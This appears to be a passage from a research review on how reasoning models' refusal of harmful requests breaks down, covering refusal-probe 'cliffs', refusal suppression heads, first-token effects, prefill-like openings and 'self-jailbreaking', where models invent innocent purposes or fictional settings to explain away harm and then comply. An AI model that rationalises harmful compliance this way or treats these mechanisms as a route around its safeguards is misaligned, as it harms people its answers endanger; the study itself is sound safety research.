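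The reminder result is some evidence that reinforcement learning did not completely and permanently remove the harm signal's influence on these models' answers. If it had, thinking about safety should not have helped much. However, the reminder also mentions refusing, so it may have made the models more likely to refuse any request. Giving them harmless requests with the same reminder would help to test this.

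Kabir and Tiganj trained models on a single category of harm. These models became almost as compliant in the other categories, with an average harmfulness score of about 4.6 across 16 categories. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may spread across topics because it acts on the refusal representation, which varies less between categories than the harm representation does. If the training had reduced only the influence of one category's harm signal, its effect should have been narrower. The broad effect is consistent with a general shift towards compliance, but also with the model giving less weight to the harm signal at a later stage, after signals from all categories have combined.

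### The refusal cliff

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so it can discuss the harm at length and still either refuse or comply. An ordinary chat model usually starts to refuse or comply with its first words.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a linear probe to track refusal as a model reasons. (This is a different team from Yin, Han and Li, who studied suppressed heads in chat models.) They trained the probe on last-layer activations at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The probe was over 95 percent accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

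In models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose gradually and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are template tokens that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers and almost absent in Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse harmful requests more reliably. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more frequent, so the reasoning seems to contribute to the fall.

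To find the source, the team isolated what each attention head contributes at the cliff and passed it to the probe, leaving out the step that squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1:

head score = W · (contribution of this head alone) + b

Here W and b are the probe's parameters. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. The team called these refusal suppression heads. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 31 and 32 percent of JailbreakBench requests. Setting the output of 3 percent of heads to zero reduced the share to below 10 percent.

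These heads resemble the competing heads in ordinary chat models. The team selected them for their strongly negative scores, which mean that each head's own output points away from refusal, as override predicts for a competing head. The method scores only what each head adds, so it cannot detect a head that weakens the harm signal by drawing attention away from it. The team also counts every answer that is not harmful as a refusal, and warns that removing many heads can make the model's text collapse, so some of the improvement could come from useless answers rather than refusals.

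The probe's high score before the cliff is less reliable than its low score after it. The training examples were either harmful and refused or harmless and answered, so the probe cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. It was also trained only on the final position, and Doda's results suggest that such a probe can be unreliable at other tokens. If it gives high scores wherever the reasoning discusses a harmful subject, a cliff would appear in any model that then complies, because only the final score would reflect whether the model will refuse. A safer model would show no cliff, since its final score would also be high. The comparison between safe and unsafe models therefore does not show whether the unsafe ones were on course to refuse until the last moment.

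### The first word and the first sentence

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at the other end of the reasoning. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they had learned to imitate its outputs, with ordinary chat models from the same families. The distilled models had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each token t, the team averaged the refusal reading over all L layers, using a refusal direction v for each layer that came from the chat model:

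S(t) = (1/L) · sum over layers l of h(t, l) · v(l)

On harmful prompts, the reasoning models' readings stayed fairly close to the chat models' readings. At the first generated token, the reasoning models' readings fell while the chat models' stayed high.

The fall may have more to do with how these models begin their reasoning than with whether they refuse. They nearly always start with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. The team estimated which words each layer favoured and compared replies that ended in refusal with those that ended in compliance. In both groups, refusal words fell in rank in the deep layers and agreeable words rose to the top. Suppressed refusal words at the start of a chat model's answer would be a sign of compliance, but in these reasoning models they can precede either outcome.

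The size of the fall also does not match how unsafe the models are. The gap between the reasoning model and its chat counterpart widened by 189 percent of the average reading in the 8-billion-parameter pair, compared with 20 percent in the 7-billion pair. Yet on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, 49 percent of the 7-billion reasoning model's answers were harmful, compared with 37 percent for the 8-billion model. The 8-billion model's reading also fell noticeably on harmless prompts, so part of its fall is not specific to harm.

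Intervening at the first token can still affect the outcome. Yang and colleagues added the refusal direction at that token alone, which reduced harmful answers to 15 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7 percent in the 8-billion-parameter one. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" reduced them to 20 and 4 percent. The forced word works like a prefill that favours refusal, and the model may simply be continuing text that starts with that word.

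The first full sentence can matter just as much. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied two of the same distilled models, along with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the outcome depended partly on the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the chain made the outcome almost certain.

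The team then cut the reasoning off at successive sentences and regenerated the rest, using 32 requests per model whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, the answers averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1 after one opening sentence, and 0.00 after another that restated the request in similar words. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

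The prompt was the same in each case, so the harm reading on it was also the same, as in a prefill attack. The distilled model in effect wrote its own prefill, and passive continuation could explain the rest of its response. But the opening could also have changed the push to comply or the influence of harm, so these results do not rule out the other explanations.

These findings make the refusal cliff harder to interpret as the moment of decision. If the first sentence of the reasoning has already settled the outcome, the fall at the end may only be the first point where a probe can detect it. This explanation applies most clearly to the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, and the cliff could have another cause for other requests.

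They also found that removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in chat models. Removing it also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. One direction may therefore capture less of the refusal decision in reasoning models than in chat models. If so, a drop along that direction would be weaker evidence that the decision has changed.

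### Acknowledging harm and explaining it away

A chain of thought that calls a request illegal and then helps with it could reflect either of two processes. The model may still estimate the harm as high but proceed anyway, which could be explained by override, down-weighting or passive continuation. Or it may reason its way to a lower estimate, for example by supposing that someone asking how to steal card details is testing a shop's security. This second process is closer to a damaged harm signal, although the damage comes from the model's own text.

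In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied the second process in open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had been further trained on harmless reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code. Given 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attempt, these reasoning models gave harmful answers 60 to 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the models they were trained from. In 20 to 60 percent of the harmful cases, depending on the model, the reasoning contained at least one sentence that explained away the safety concern, often by inventing an innocent purpose or a fictional setting. The remaining harmful answers had no such sentence, so explaining away the concern cannot be the whole reason for compliance.

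In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach separately asked three of the models whether the requests were safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 percent of the time. All the requests were harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100 percent. The written acknowledgements are more relevant than these scores, but they do not show whether the model's estimate of harm stayed high until it answered.

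Yong and Bach took readings along a direction for perceived harmfulness in s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-7B. They report that the reading was lower in sentences that argued around the concern. The model also had a much higher reading for compliance than the Qwen model it was built on. In the illustrative model, lowering h from 0.95 to 0.6 or raising the push to comply from 0 to 4 alone still leaves refusal more likely than compliance, but making both changes reduces the probability of refusal to 10 percent.

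Adding the harmfulness direction right after such a sentence restored refusals. This is evidence against complete down-weighting if the direction represents harm rather than refusal. It does not show that the lower harm estimate caused the compliance, because extra harm signal would also restore refusal under override. The direction may also partly represent the label the model is about to give, because Yong and Bach derived it by instructing the model to label requests as safe or unsafe.

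The transcript also does not show which process took place, because written reasoning may not reflect the computation that decided the answer. Yin and colleagues cite earlier findings of this kind as a reason for using probes. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed, by holding the chain of thought fixed, that it can still affect the outcome, but a sentence can have an effect without containing the real reason for the answer. Nothing in the two similar openings explained why one led to compliance and the other to refusal.

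The order of events in s1.1-7B is a particular reason for caution, because Yong and Bach took the high compliance reading at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The model may therefore have been inclined to comply first, and then invented the innocent purpose as text that naturally leads to a helpful answer. The invented purpose could still have contributed to compliance by lowering the harm estimate further.
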